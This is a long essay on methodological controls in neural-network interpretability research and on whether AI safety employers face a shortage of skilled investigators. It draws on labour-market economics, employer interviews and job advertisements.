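In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The standard analysis tested many places separately, so some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to neural networks. Researchers run their whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for, usually one with random weights, and check whether the analysis still seems to find it.

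One of its experiments tests for sentiment in BERT, an older language model from Google. For each layer, the experimenters trained a linear probe on 1,000 sentences to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers and trained the same kind of probe again, repeating this 100 times. To get the p-value, they counted the random networks that did at least as well as the trained one, added one, and divided by 101. If none did, p is 0.0099, and if seven did, it is 0.079.

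Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers showed an upward trend. A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn for itself that "dreadful" goes with bad reviews. The researcher may then credit the network with something the probe learned.

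The right control depends on the claim. Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. This time the experimenters kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before any processing, and randomised only the layers that process them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the final layer, so they had learned something about geography. But anyone who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with much that was already in the embeddings.

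These controls take little compute, so leaving them out is hard to excuse. Twenty untrained, random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons* itself calls this a low bar, because an explanation can beat every random network and still be wrong.

### Intervening

A probe that passes its controls shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may never use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Ablation is the simplest way to do this, but it can mislead when a network has more than one route to the same output.

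Suppose a network has one input, either 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. If an investigator switches off only A, the output doesn't change, because the input still reaches it through B. The same is true if he switches off only B. After these two careful ablations, he might conclude that neither unit matters, although switching off both leaves the output stuck at 0.

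*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this network to show that a wrong explanation can pass a standard test, in which the investigator switches off everything the explanation leaves out and checks that the output stays the same. "A carries the input", "B carries the input" and "both do" all pass. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple and both are incomplete. To detect the error, the investigator has to force a unit to take a value it wouldn't otherwise have taken. If the input is 0 and he sets B to 1, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if only A mattered.

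With two units, anybody can see which intervention to try. In a large network, the spare routes may operate only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. To choose interventions, researchers need ideas about how the network might be doing the task, which the test does not provide.

### Rival explanations

Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are close to useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. When he dismisses a paper, it is often because he sees a simple, boring explanation that the authors never tested.

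In one of their datasets, Kantamneni's group found a single latent that separated text by ChatGPT from text by people with a score of 0.82. (The score is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text ranks above a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gets 0.5.) The latent responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine texts in this dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so the score may not show that the language model has a concept of machine-written prose.

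Another latent seemed to recognise mentions of living rooms and scored 0.99 on English sentences, but it scored 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They had considered the rival explanation that the latent responded to an English phrase and not to the idea. When they translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French, which supported this explanation.

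How a researcher picks examples also matters. Suppose a description of a latent fits 60 per cent of the texts that activate it. A researcher who reads a hundred of these texts and prints the ten best will have ten examples that fit. If she draws ten at random, the chance that all of them fit is about 0.6 per cent. *My Research Process* therefore advises random sampling for case studies, except when the claim is only that at least one example exists.

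### Research taste

Both groups that tested autoencoders used strong baselines and made predictions that could fail, but specialists still disagreed about what the results meant. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with a latent for every concept the model uses, might not produce probes that generalise better to unfamiliar data. He thought the experiments tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues leave open whether their autoencoder missed the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept.

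Marks had a further complaint, which no extra baseline could have answered. He thought interpretability researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing practical tasks, because they picked ones where interpretability had little realistic chance of helping. This is a criticism of their research taste, the judgement about which questions are worth asking, how to scope them and when to stop. The DeepMind team had thought about its choice. It wanted a task that it could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which autoencoders might have an edge, but it later became less confident in its argument for the edge. (The team has since changed its whole approach to interpretability, as Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.)

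Marks's criticism seems partly fair. If even a perfect tool might fail a test, then a tool's failure on that test is weak evidence against it. But people had promoted autoencoders as a large step forward, and such an advance should be visible in more than a few hand-picked tasks. The DeepMind team made this point about the research as a whole and didn't rest its conclusion on one experiment.

Researchers also need taste for much smaller decisions, such as which oddities to investigate, because they come across dozens in a project and can follow up only a few. While preparing its data, the DeepMind team noticed that harmful and harmless examples differed in their formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. Somebody had to decide that this difference deserved attention. A probe could have used it to get a high score without detecting harm.

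### What can be written down and taught

Much of the list fits on a page. A student can learn the calculation with seeds in an afternoon, and a supervisor can check whether she did it. The same is true of random networks, random sampling, and fixing the hypothesis before the run. *The Dead Salmons* sets out a procedure in which researchers state what behaviour they are explaining, test the explanation against random alternatives, report the uncertainty, and list the rival explanations they haven't excluded. An optimiser who already runs clean comparisons would have little trouble with any of this, and the few weeks that the first premise depends on might well be enough.

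Written rules help less with deciding which baseline is strong enough or which rival explanation is worth testing. The mistake involving the highest activation values came from following a sensible rule. Nanda also warns that telling people to be more sceptical hardly works, because researchers who aren't sceptical enough feel that they are just doing research. He suggests setting regular times to step back from the work and asking other people, especially a mentor, what else could explain the result.

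A researcher probably learns each part of the work faster the sooner she finds out that she was wrong. She can often tell within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but she may need six months to learn that a project was badly chosen. If she does one project after another, she can test only about six choices in three years, and luck affects all the results. A mentor who has watched forty projects can object to a bad choice within the first week, which is the best argument that taste needs apprenticeship. A reader who replied to Nanda's guide said he became passable first at writing up results, then at testing hypotheses, then at exploring, and last at finding ideas. That order fits the argument, though one person's recollection isn't much evidence.

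The autoencoder study is one example of how a mentor and junior researchers divide the work. Kantamneni and Engels, the juniors, led it in the MATS programme, and Nanda was the main senior author. According to the paper's list of contributions, Engels came up with the comparison between the two practitioners, and Nanda provided "leadership, direction, and advice". That comparison was the central piece of the experimental design. We can't tell how the two juniors would have done without Nanda, and people don't write papers about apprenticeships that failed.

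Research taste might also be teachable in writing. Published papers rarely describe the projects that researchers abandoned, or why they spent a week on one anomaly and ignored another. A few hundred honest records of such decisions and their outcomes might replace some of a mentor's experience. Medical students learn partly from written cases in a similar way.

### Measuring taste

"Taste" can count as a skill because several tests could show that a researcher with a reputation for it lacks it. Without such tests, sceptics would be right to object that the term is too vague and that successful researchers use it to flatter themselves, since anyone whose project worked can claim to have had good taste.

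The easiest test of research taste is prediction. Researchers read descriptions of fifty completed but unpublished experiments and give a probability for each possible result. Each forecast is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the result happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. People with taste should do better than people who only know the methods. But knowledge of the field also improves scores, and somebody could predict the results of dull experiments perfectly without ever thinking of an interesting one.

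A better test would have participants choose the experiments. Each would get a network with a planted fault, as in the auditing game, and could run perhaps ten experiments. The score would be how often they find the fault and how many experiments they need. Someone with good judgement should keep choosing experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results. Giving every participant the same checklist of standard precautions would help separate judgement from knowledge of those precautions.

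The ability to choose good projects is harder to test. An organiser could ask experienced researchers to rank twenty proposals, have all twenty carried out, and ask judges who haven't seen the rankings to assess the results. This would be expensive, and twenty projects would give a rough answer at best. As a first step, two experts could rank the same proposals separately, which would cost almost nothing. If their rankings agree no more than two random lists would, they probably don't share a skill at choosing projects. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they do, because both experts might simply favour whatever is fashionable.

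Any of these tests could compare people at different stages. If optimisers did as well as experienced investigators after a month with a good checklist, taste would be quick to acquire, so a lack of it would be a poor explanation for any shortage. If they were still far behind after a year of their own projects but caught up under a good mentor, the number of mentors would limit how fast the supply of investigators could grow.

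## What would count as a shortage of these skills

The number of mentors is a problem only if the field lacks investigators, and people can mean at least four things when they call a skill scarce. Suppose forty people can investigate large networks well. Forty is few in absolute terms, but if employers want only thirty, ten are looking for work. If employers would hire sixty at current salaries, twenty jobs go unfilled. Even if every employer has all the investigators it wants, society may need more, because much of the benefit of explaining a network goes to people who don't pay for the research. Or the forty may be only the people employers know about, and another forty could have the skill but no publications or references to prove it.

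The second premise, that investigative skill is scarcer than optimisation skill relative to the demand for each, concerns unfilled demand rather than social need. The distinction matters because the labour market corrects only unfilled demand, as Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*. When employers can't fill their posts, salaries rise, and some students choose the field as a result. If the research would be valuable but nobody has the money to hire for it, salaries stay where they are and draw nobody new into the field. Similarly, Marginal Revolution's *Is there a shortage of STEM workers in the United States?* (2013) notes that flat wages suggest employers have enough workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), but society might still gain from having more.

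### Why a shortage can last while pay rises

In the 1950s American employers complained that they couldn't find enough engineers and scientists. Such a shortage should raise pay, but *Demand and Supply* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) found that engineers' pay, relative to that of all wage and salary employees, was about a third lower in the early 1950s than in 1929. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) objected that the complaints dated only from the Korean War, so a trend over decades was irrelevant. The objection was probably right, since *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers* (Folk, 1968) used later data and found that engineers' relative pay had risen from 1953 into the 1960s.

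Arrow and Capron also explained how a shortage can persist in a free market. Employers who can't fill their posts raise pay, but this takes time. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the salary that would fill every post keeps rising, and actual salaries never catch up. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) works out the mathematics, assuming that pay rises at a speed proportional to the number of vacancies.

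An example with invented figures shows the result. The market for investigators starts with no vacancies, and each year employers want 30 more investigators at any given salary. A pay rise of $10,000 makes employers want 10 fewer and attracts 5 more people, so it removes 15 vacancies. Employers raise pay by $500 a year for every vacancy. With X vacancies, the number therefore changes by 30 − 0.75X a year. About 21 vacancies build up in the first year, and the total levels off at 40. Pay is then rising by $20,000 a year, which removes vacancies as fast as new demand creates them. But pay stays about $27,000 below the salary that would fill every post. If employers raised pay twice as fast for each vacancy, the total would level off at 20, but pay would still rise by $20,000 a year. If demand stopped growing, half the vacancies would disappear within a year.

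In a shortage of this kind, pay and vacancies both stay high for years, and pay keeps rising. If employers complain about vacancies but offer the same salary every year, the vacancies have another explanation.

Arrow's model also covers several markets at once, because an engineer can often do a mathematician's job. When demand grows in one of these markets, pay usually rises in all of them, even where demand hasn't changed. If some researchers can do both kinds of work, a boom in hiring optimisers will raise investigators' pay too. An increase in investigators' pay is therefore weak evidence that employers want more of them. A faster increase than in optimisers' pay would be better evidence.

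Employers have understandable reasons for reacting slowly. According to Folk, salary surveys cover broad groups of workers, company rules cap offers, and an employer that pays too little still fills some posts and keeps many of its staff. The quality of its staff falls, but quality is hard to measure, so an organisation can lose many of its best people over a few years of low pay before managers notice.

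Supply is also slow to change. *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2018) describes the view in earlier economic research that the number of scientists and engineers responds little to pay at first, because people have to complete degrees. ITIF's *What's the difference between an engineer and a half priced TV* compares this to ten shoppers bidding for five televisions, where higher bids affect who gets a television but not how many there are. The delay can also turn a shortage into a glut. The US National Academies describe a "cobweb" cycle in which high pay draws students into engineering and they all graduate about four years later.

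### Shortages that did not appear

Employers and officials have announced shortages of scientists for some seventy years, and many of the announcements proved wrong. In the 1960s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a deficit of 267,000 engineers by 1970. The figure was hard to interpret, Folk argued, because employers would bid up salaries long before that many posts were empty. Butz and colleagues looked for a shortage of scientists with doctorates around 2000 and found that people with professional degrees, such as law or medicine, earned more than people with doctorates at nearly every age. Unemployment among chemists and new doctors of mathematics had risen or levelled off during the 1990s, while the general rate fell. The data were patchy, but they suggested a surplus more than a shortage.

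Programmers seemed scarce in the late 1990s. Kling recalls in *There is No Labor Shortage* that by 2002 some of them had been out of work for months.

*Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains how claims of a shortage go wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast more than three times the actual growth in computer and mathematical jobs for 2000–2010, and less than half the actual growth for 2010–2020. Full employment means about 4 per cent unemployment across the whole economy but closer to 2 per cent in computer jobs, so Microsoft's Brad Smith used the wrong benchmark in 2012 when he argued that 3.4 per cent unemployment showed computer workers were scarce. The article adds that the businesses, universities and research agencies that lead these discussions gain when the country trains or imports more scientists.

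This is a good reason to distrust an AI company's unsupported statement that it can't find enough investigators, but not to conclude that the statement is false. Most of the failed claims concerned the whole scientific workforce, and averages over millions of people can hide a shortage in a small speciality. Folk found that aeronautical and electrical engineers were persistently in short supply after 1953, while civil and chemical engineers were plentiful. No national statistic would show a shortage of a few hundred investigators.

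### Thin markets

The market for researchers who can explain neural networks is so small that matching them with employers is slow and wages are weak evidence of a shortage. A single raise can distort average pay. If ten of these researchers earn $300,000 each and a company raises one's pay to $1.3 million to stop him leaving, the average rises by a third, though the other nine earn what they did before.

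Pay can also stay flat during a real shortage. Suppose a laboratory has 20 investigators on $300,000 each and wants to hire another, whose work it values at $500,000 a year but who won't come for less than $320,000. If the laboratory has to pay everyone equally, hiring him costs $320,000 plus 20 rises of $20,000, or $720,000, so it leaves the post empty and keeps advertising it at $300,000. A laboratory with many small competitors would soon lose its existing staff at that salary, but one with two or three competitors might not. Folk describes a similar problem in American schools, whose fixed salary scales kept them from paying mathematics teachers more than other teachers. As a result, unqualified people taught many of the mathematics classes.

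Slow matching also makes vacancies a misleading measure of shortage. If an employer meets suitable candidates at random, twice a year on average, it has about a 14 per cent chance of meeting none in a given year. A single post could easily stay open for a year through bad luck.

### Signs of a shortage

Because each sign is unreliable in a thin market, several together are worth much more than one.

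| Sign | What it supports | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative posts stay open longer than optimisation posts | Unfilled demand | A slow hiring process, or an unrealistic list of requirements |
| Investigators earn more than optimisers with similar experience, and the gap grows | Unfilled demand | A few exceptional offers |
| Employers recruit mainly from one another (poaching) | Few experienced people | Employers who trust only a rival's judgement of candidates |
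| Employers lower their requirements | Unfilled demand | Requirements that were never necessary |
| Employers can't spend their hiring budgets | Unfilled demand | A lack of computing power or supervisors |
| Rejected applicants later do excellent work elsewhere | Unrecognised ability | Applicants who learned the skill afterwards |

A pay premium is ambiguous evidence of a shortage. Lemieux (2026) argues in *There Is No Labor Shortage* that high wages simply show that workers are in demand. A stable premium may only reflect longer training, so the table's criterion is a growing one. Job advertisements are even less reliable. In 1958, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* noted that employers who had laid off engineers a few months earlier were taking out large advertisements for similar engineers.

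Lowered requirements are a useful sign of a shortage because employers often adapt without reporting a vacancy. When engineers with doctorates are scarce, technicians take over some of their tasks, according to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*. A laboratory might similarly drop a planned study of why a network fails and have an engineer run a standard set of tests instead. The records would then show neither the vacancy nor the planned study.

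The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that the US government use an index of ten measurable indicators to identify shortages, partly to avoid relying on what employers say. Britain's official Migration Advisory Committee also uses indicators to decide which occupations are short of workers, but always combines them with judgement. The committee's approach seems more realistic for investigators, because their job titles don't distinguish them from optimisers, so somebody has to read the job descriptions.

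None of these signs measures how much society needs these skills. Measuring that would mean estimating the value of the missing research, which requires judging how dangerous or useful unexplained networks are.

### A limit set by supervision

Some invented figures show how much a reliance on mentors could limit growth, however high salaries go. Fifty senior investigators each train three juniors for three years. Of the 150 juniors, 30 per cent, or 45, become senior, and nobody leaves, so there are then 95 seniors. Demand for seniors also starts at 50 but grows by 60 per cent a year, so after three years employers want about 205 (50 × 1.6³), which is 110 more than there are.

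The next table halves or doubles one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Seniors after three years | Demand | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 205 | 110 |
| Each senior trains six juniors | 140 | 205 | 65 |
| 60 per cent of juniors become senior | 140 | 205 | 65 |
| Training takes 18 months | 181 | 205 | 24 |
| Demand grows by 30 per cent a year | 95 | 110 | 15 |

Faster training helps more than larger groups or a higher success rate, because the new seniors start training juniors of their own halfway through. But growth in demand matters most. If demand grows by 60 per cent a year, even a programme in which every junior succeeded would produce only 200 seniors. Forecasters have also been worst at predicting demand, and 60 per cent growth rarely lasts long in any field. Like the old projections for engineers, the model also leaves out pay. If senior investigators became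 very expensive, employers would want fewer than 205.

The model assumes that nobody becomes senior in any other way. If 20 experienced physicists or neuroscientists a year could switch to investigating networks without supervision, there would be 155 seniors after three years, and the shortfall would be 50. That is a bigger improvement than doubling the number of juniors. But companies may hire seniors away from training juniors. If ten of the original fifty seniors moved to posts without juniors at the start, there would be only 86 seniors after three years.

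People worried about the same thing in the 1960s, when industrial research was growing quickly and seemed likely to hire away the professors who trained new scientists. Folk found little sign of this at the graduate level. The universities that trained researchers could still hire enough staff, professors moved from undergraduate to graduate teaching, and the number of graduate degrees kept rising. The colleges that struggled to find professors trained few researchers. Investigators of neural networks may be less fortunate, since their field is young and has no large reserve of experienced people in industry. But Folk's evidence suggests that limited supervision can restrict training less than a simple calculation implies.

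### Few investigators or few jobs

It is hard to tell from outside whether a field has too few investigators or too few jobs for them, because in both cases teams are small, few papers explain why networks behave as they do, and most researchers do something else. If forty people work as investigators, employers might want eighty and be able to find only forty, or two hundred people might be able to do the work while employers pay for only forty. In the second case, most of the other 160 would probably be working as optimisers, so they would not appear in any count of people looking for investigative jobs.

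The clearest evidence would come from a sudden change in demand, such as a funder paying for twenty new posts. If researchers with these skills are scarce, the new employer has to hire them from other laboratories, which then advertise for replacements, and the total number employed barely grows for the first year or two. The posts fill within weeks, at the usual salary and standard and without taking staff from other laboratories, if jobs are what is scarce. A laboratory closing its team would also be informative, because its former staff would find similar work almost immediately if there were a shortage.

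When employers fail to recognise ability, posts can stay empty while able people can't get them. An employer might receive 1,000 applications, 20 of them from people who would be good at the job. If its screening test passes 80 per cent of the able applicants and 10 per cent of the others, 16 able people will pass along with 98 others. If it can offer trial periods to only 20 of these 114, it will find about three of the able ones. The employer will then report a shortage in good faith, although 17 other able people applied. It could check for this by giving a random sample of rejected applicants a network with a planted fault and counting how many can diagnose it.

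Whether there is a shortage may also depend on seniority. A laboratory with too few senior researchers can't supervise many juniors, so it offers few junior posts, and beginners have to compete for them. Introductory courses would then add more beginners without filling the senior posts. Figures that combine the two levels could show plenty of applicants for every job while the senior posts stay empty.

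## What hiring and pay show

Asking employers is the most direct way to find out whether they lack investigators. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed employers in early 2024 and late 2025. It didn't sort people into investigators and optimisers in either round, so the answers need some interpretation.

### What employers wanted in 2024

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours, and the interviewers promised anonymity. They summarised what people broadly agreed on but did not count how many held each view. MATS used the results to decide whom to admit and how to train them. It also asked for donations at the end of the post, so it had some interest in finding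 demand for the people it could supply.

The interviewers sorted researchers into three types. An Iterator is a strong experimenter who gets results quickly and uses them to choose the next experiment. A Connector links experiments to theory and often starts a new research agenda. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but is most useful for managing people and projects, or for communicating. Different employers wanted different types:

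| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The company teams had a long backlog of experiments. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and didn't want a second, but as they approached 20 staff they began to need managers. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies did. In the discussion under the post, one interviewer recalled many employers saying something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors".

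This is not necessarily a demand for fifty investigators, because Iterators and investigators are not the same. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two of the examples given of Iterators, are certainly both investigators. But yams and colleagues propose to identify Iterators by their output and speed. Of two researchers with equally good papers and equal time in academia, they consider the one with more papers the better Iterator, and of two applicants with the same score on a programming test, the faster one. Neither comparison shows whether someone can design an experiment to distinguish between two explanations, and an optimiser who tried one learning-rate schedule after another and kept whatever worked would do well on both.

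The skills described for experienced Iterators are closer to an investigator's. They make varied predictions about how an experiment will turn out and can plan a series of experiments without supervision. The companies' backlog also included questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and turning a question into an experiment is an investigator's job. So some of the demand was for investigators, but the interviews don't show how much.

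Small organisations' preference for Iterators over machine-learning engineers has the same limitation. An employer with eight staff would apparently rather hire someone who runs experiments than someone who mainly builds software, but optimisers run experiments too, and the fastest of them would look like excellent Iterators.

The interviews also show that a skill can be hard to acquire without being in short supply. Connectors take years to develop because they learn by arguing with experts who have little time. An able programmer can become a useful Iterator fairly quickly, although someone from outside the field may need six months or more of further study. Yet employers wanted Iterators, while more aspiring Connectors applied to MATS and similar programmes than employers seemed ready to hire. One employer, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be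 really good.

A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection seems right, because a Connector who could start a valuable new organisation doesn't appear in any existing employer's hiring plan. The interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations.

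### The shortage of supervisors in 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". Most of the interviews concerned technical work.

Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but many couldn't take on more juniors because they had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even with money available, they hired only people who could choose their own projects and work with little guidance. The invented figures in the previous section illustrated this limit on supervision, but the interviews provide no numbers that could replace them. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

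The report calls research taste, including the ability to set priorities without constant guidance, perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate. Neither round of interviews contains a more direct statement that part of investigative skill is scarce. But optimisers also need taste. A team might have ten promising changes to an architecture and only enough computing power to test two at full size, so it has to choose well. Employers who complain about a lack of taste may therefore be looking for either kind of researcher.

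Employers also had trouble recognising research taste. They relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trusted, because they learned much less from interviews and publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use, since professors routinely describe their students as brilliant. Some employers found even a three-month project too short to distinguish an independent researcher from somebody who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

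MATS found a split between research and implementation at the leading AI companies. Researchers test new ideas for making models safer, and implementers build those ideas into the models that customers use. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Implementation is mostly optimisation, and it takes years of software experience. Nobody can practise it outside such a company, so the companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers.

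Internal hiring makes it harder to compare the demand for the two skills. A company that moves ten engineers from a product team to safety implementation needs ten more people with optimisation skill, but it may never advertise those jobs. If the same company advertises two research posts, an outsider sees two vacancies for possible investigators and none for optimisers.

MATS mostly trains people early in their careers, so it gains little from reporting that employers can't absorb enough of them, which makes the finding more credible. Its statement that fellowships like its own play a crucial role in hiring deserves more caution.

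### Surveys that found other gaps

Another survey of employers does not support the view that investigators are the main shortage in AI safety. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd carried out for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations which people were hardest to find. The published list includes no researchers. Its four entries are good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

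This counts against the second premise, but not heavily. The 38 organisations did different kinds of work, and a think tank in Brussels is unlikely to name interpretability researchers as its biggest gap. Barnes doesn't report how many respondents ran technical teams or how many named each profile. His article is advice for job hunters, and 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board, has a reason to emphasise gaps that readers could fill. One of the four entries does agree with the MATS interviews, because a chief of staff is a kind of Amplifier, the type that growing organisations told MATS in 2024 they most needed.

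BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports on conversations with more than ten hiring managers at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. BlueDot runs introductory courses and recommends one at the end of the article. The managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks of AI. BlueDot's example of a research lead can scope a question, choose a method, organise the work, explain the findings and ask good questions that open up new directions, which is close to a description of research taste.

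But BlueDot describes engineering, communications and policy leads in much the same way. For each role, the managers wanted someone with a strong record who needed no supervision. They seem to have lacked experienced people in general, not just investigators.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of roughly three years of publications about hiring in the field, describes the same pattern. Technical teams lacked senior researchers and research managers, and other teams lacked senior operations staff. Foundations often gave grant-making posts to people with little professional experience. A generalist opening might attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the organisation's expectations. A young, fast-growing field will be short of experienced people in every occupation, whether or not investigation is unusually hard to learn.

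The review relies on the MATS interviews for much of what it says about researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Its author had been in the field for only four months and warns that a few organisations, MATS in particular, wrote most of the sources. Many of those sources also don't specify whether "research" means technical or policy research.

### Engineers as the bottleneck

Some employers have said instead that the shortage is of engineers. In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), an Anthropic employee wrote that although the company would always like more researchers, a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told him the same. He said that anyone who could make a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library would get an interview immediately.

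Anthropic applied the argument to interpretability in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). Its early interpretability papers had needed little engineering, but the team then moved from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team had 18 members at the time and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers.

One of the team's problems was shuffling data. The team trains sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations, and unless it shuffles the activations first, the autoencoder learns patterns that come only from their order. For a paper it published in October 2023, the team had 100 terabytes of activations. It split the shuffling into many jobs that each produced one slice of the shuffled data, but each job had to read the entire dataset to collect its slice. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes, the team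 needs 1,000 jobs, which together read 100,000 terabytes.

The team then switched to shuffling in several passes. In each pass, a job reads only its own share of the data, shuffles it and distributes it across a hundred files. This leaves many separate shuffles, each a hundred times smaller than before. With jobs of the same size, three passes are enough for 100 terabytes, and the jobs read about 300 terabytes in total. Shuffling had taken days, but after the switch the team no longer had to think about it.

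Researchers without this kind of help would have spent much of their time waiting for data. A member of the interpretability team wrote in reply to yams and colleagues that the work on Claude 3 Sonnet would have been impossible without research engineers, and ranked managers as the team's most important hires that spring. One of the MATS interviewers answered that each manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators, and that a research engineer is a kind of Iterator.

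The argument for engineers suggests that in 2024 one well-known interpretability team could use more engineers before it needed more people to think of experiments. That is evidence against the second premise at one employer, though it comes from a recruiting article addressed to engineers. The argument doesn't show that optimisation skill is scarce, because shuffling 100 terabytes efficiently doesn't reduce a language model's loss, and somebody could do it well without knowing how to train one.

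In January 2026, Anthropic said in its notice for a *Research Manager, Interpretability* that the team had no open management posts but was hiring research engineers and research scientists. The company may have hired managers or promoted them from within. Either way, a shortage of managers that had seemed likely to limit the team's growth had ended, at least for the moment, in less than two years.

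Anthropic asks applicants for its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* post to have a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. They should be comfortable with "messy experimental science" and willing to write up results even when they find nothing. Everybody on the team writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results. Anthropic tells applicants with no publications to apply for the engineering post instead.

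These are requirements for investigators who can also program. The team accepts scientists from any field, which makes the pool of candidates much larger, and in 2024 it already had members from neuroscience, biology and physics. But it also requires some work on interpretability, which narrows the pool. An experienced biologist who has never examined a neural network could meet most of the requirements but would have to do an interpretability project first.

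### What Anthropic offers to pay

If researchers who can explain neural networks were scarcer than those who can improve their performance, employers should be raising pay faster for the former. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisements allow a rough comparison of the two groups' pay within one company.

| Date | Post | Advertised salary | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Research Scientist, Interpretability | $315,000–560,000 | Base pay |
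| January | Research Engineer, Pre-training | $340,000–425,000 | Base pay |
| January | Research Manager, Interpretability (not open) | $340,000–425,000 | Base pay |
| March | Research Scientist, Interpretability | $350,000–850,000 | Annual compensation |
| June | Research Scientist, Interpretability | $350,000–850,000 | Annual compensation |
| June | Research Engineer, Pretraining | $350,000–850,000 | Annual compensation |

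Pre-training is the long first stage of training a language model, and the engineers who do it mostly work on improving performance. In January, Anthropic advertised a lower minimum salary for interpretability scientists than for its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* role, but a much higher maximum. The midpoint of the scientists' range was about 14 per cent higher. Some of that difference may come from the titles, since scientists often earn more than engineers whatever they work on. By June, according to copies of the advertisements on other job sites, Anthropic was offering both groups the same range.

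These pay ranges show no sign of a growing premium for interpretability researchers, but they are too wide to rule one out. Anthropic could pay its interpretability scientists $700,000 on average and its pretraining engineers $450,000 and still stay within them. It could also keep the ranges equal as a matter of policy, even if one kind of post were much harder to fill. The rise in the maximum from $560,000 to $850,000 isn't good evidence of a shortage either, because the company switched from describing the figures as base pay to describing them as annual compensation at the same time.

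In January, Anthropic advertised annual compensation of $500,000 to $850,000 for a post in which experience of building reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) would help. For another post, which called for some familiarity with technical safety research, it offered base pay of $315,000 to $340,000. The large gap between these two selected advertisements is weak evidence that optimisers are paid more, because annual compensation can include more than base pay and the posts may differ in seniority as well as in skill.

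Older figures from the whole industry suggest that optimisers were scarce too. In Interconnects' *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)*, an account of looking for work in October 2023, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that OpenAI was offering top researchers base salaries of about $1 million. Total offers to the very best new doctoral graduates had risen to about $850,000, from $500,000 or $600,000 before ChatGPT's release. He wrote that too many organisations wanted to build language models and too few people knew how. Arrow's model predicts that a real shortage will produce both rising pay and unfilled posts, and these employers wanted people who could build and train models.

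Lambert's speciality was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Few people had done it, so several companies made him offers. He expected that to change within six months as others learned the method. A severe shortage of people who know a new technique can therefore end quickly, whereas a shortage of research taste would presumably last longer.

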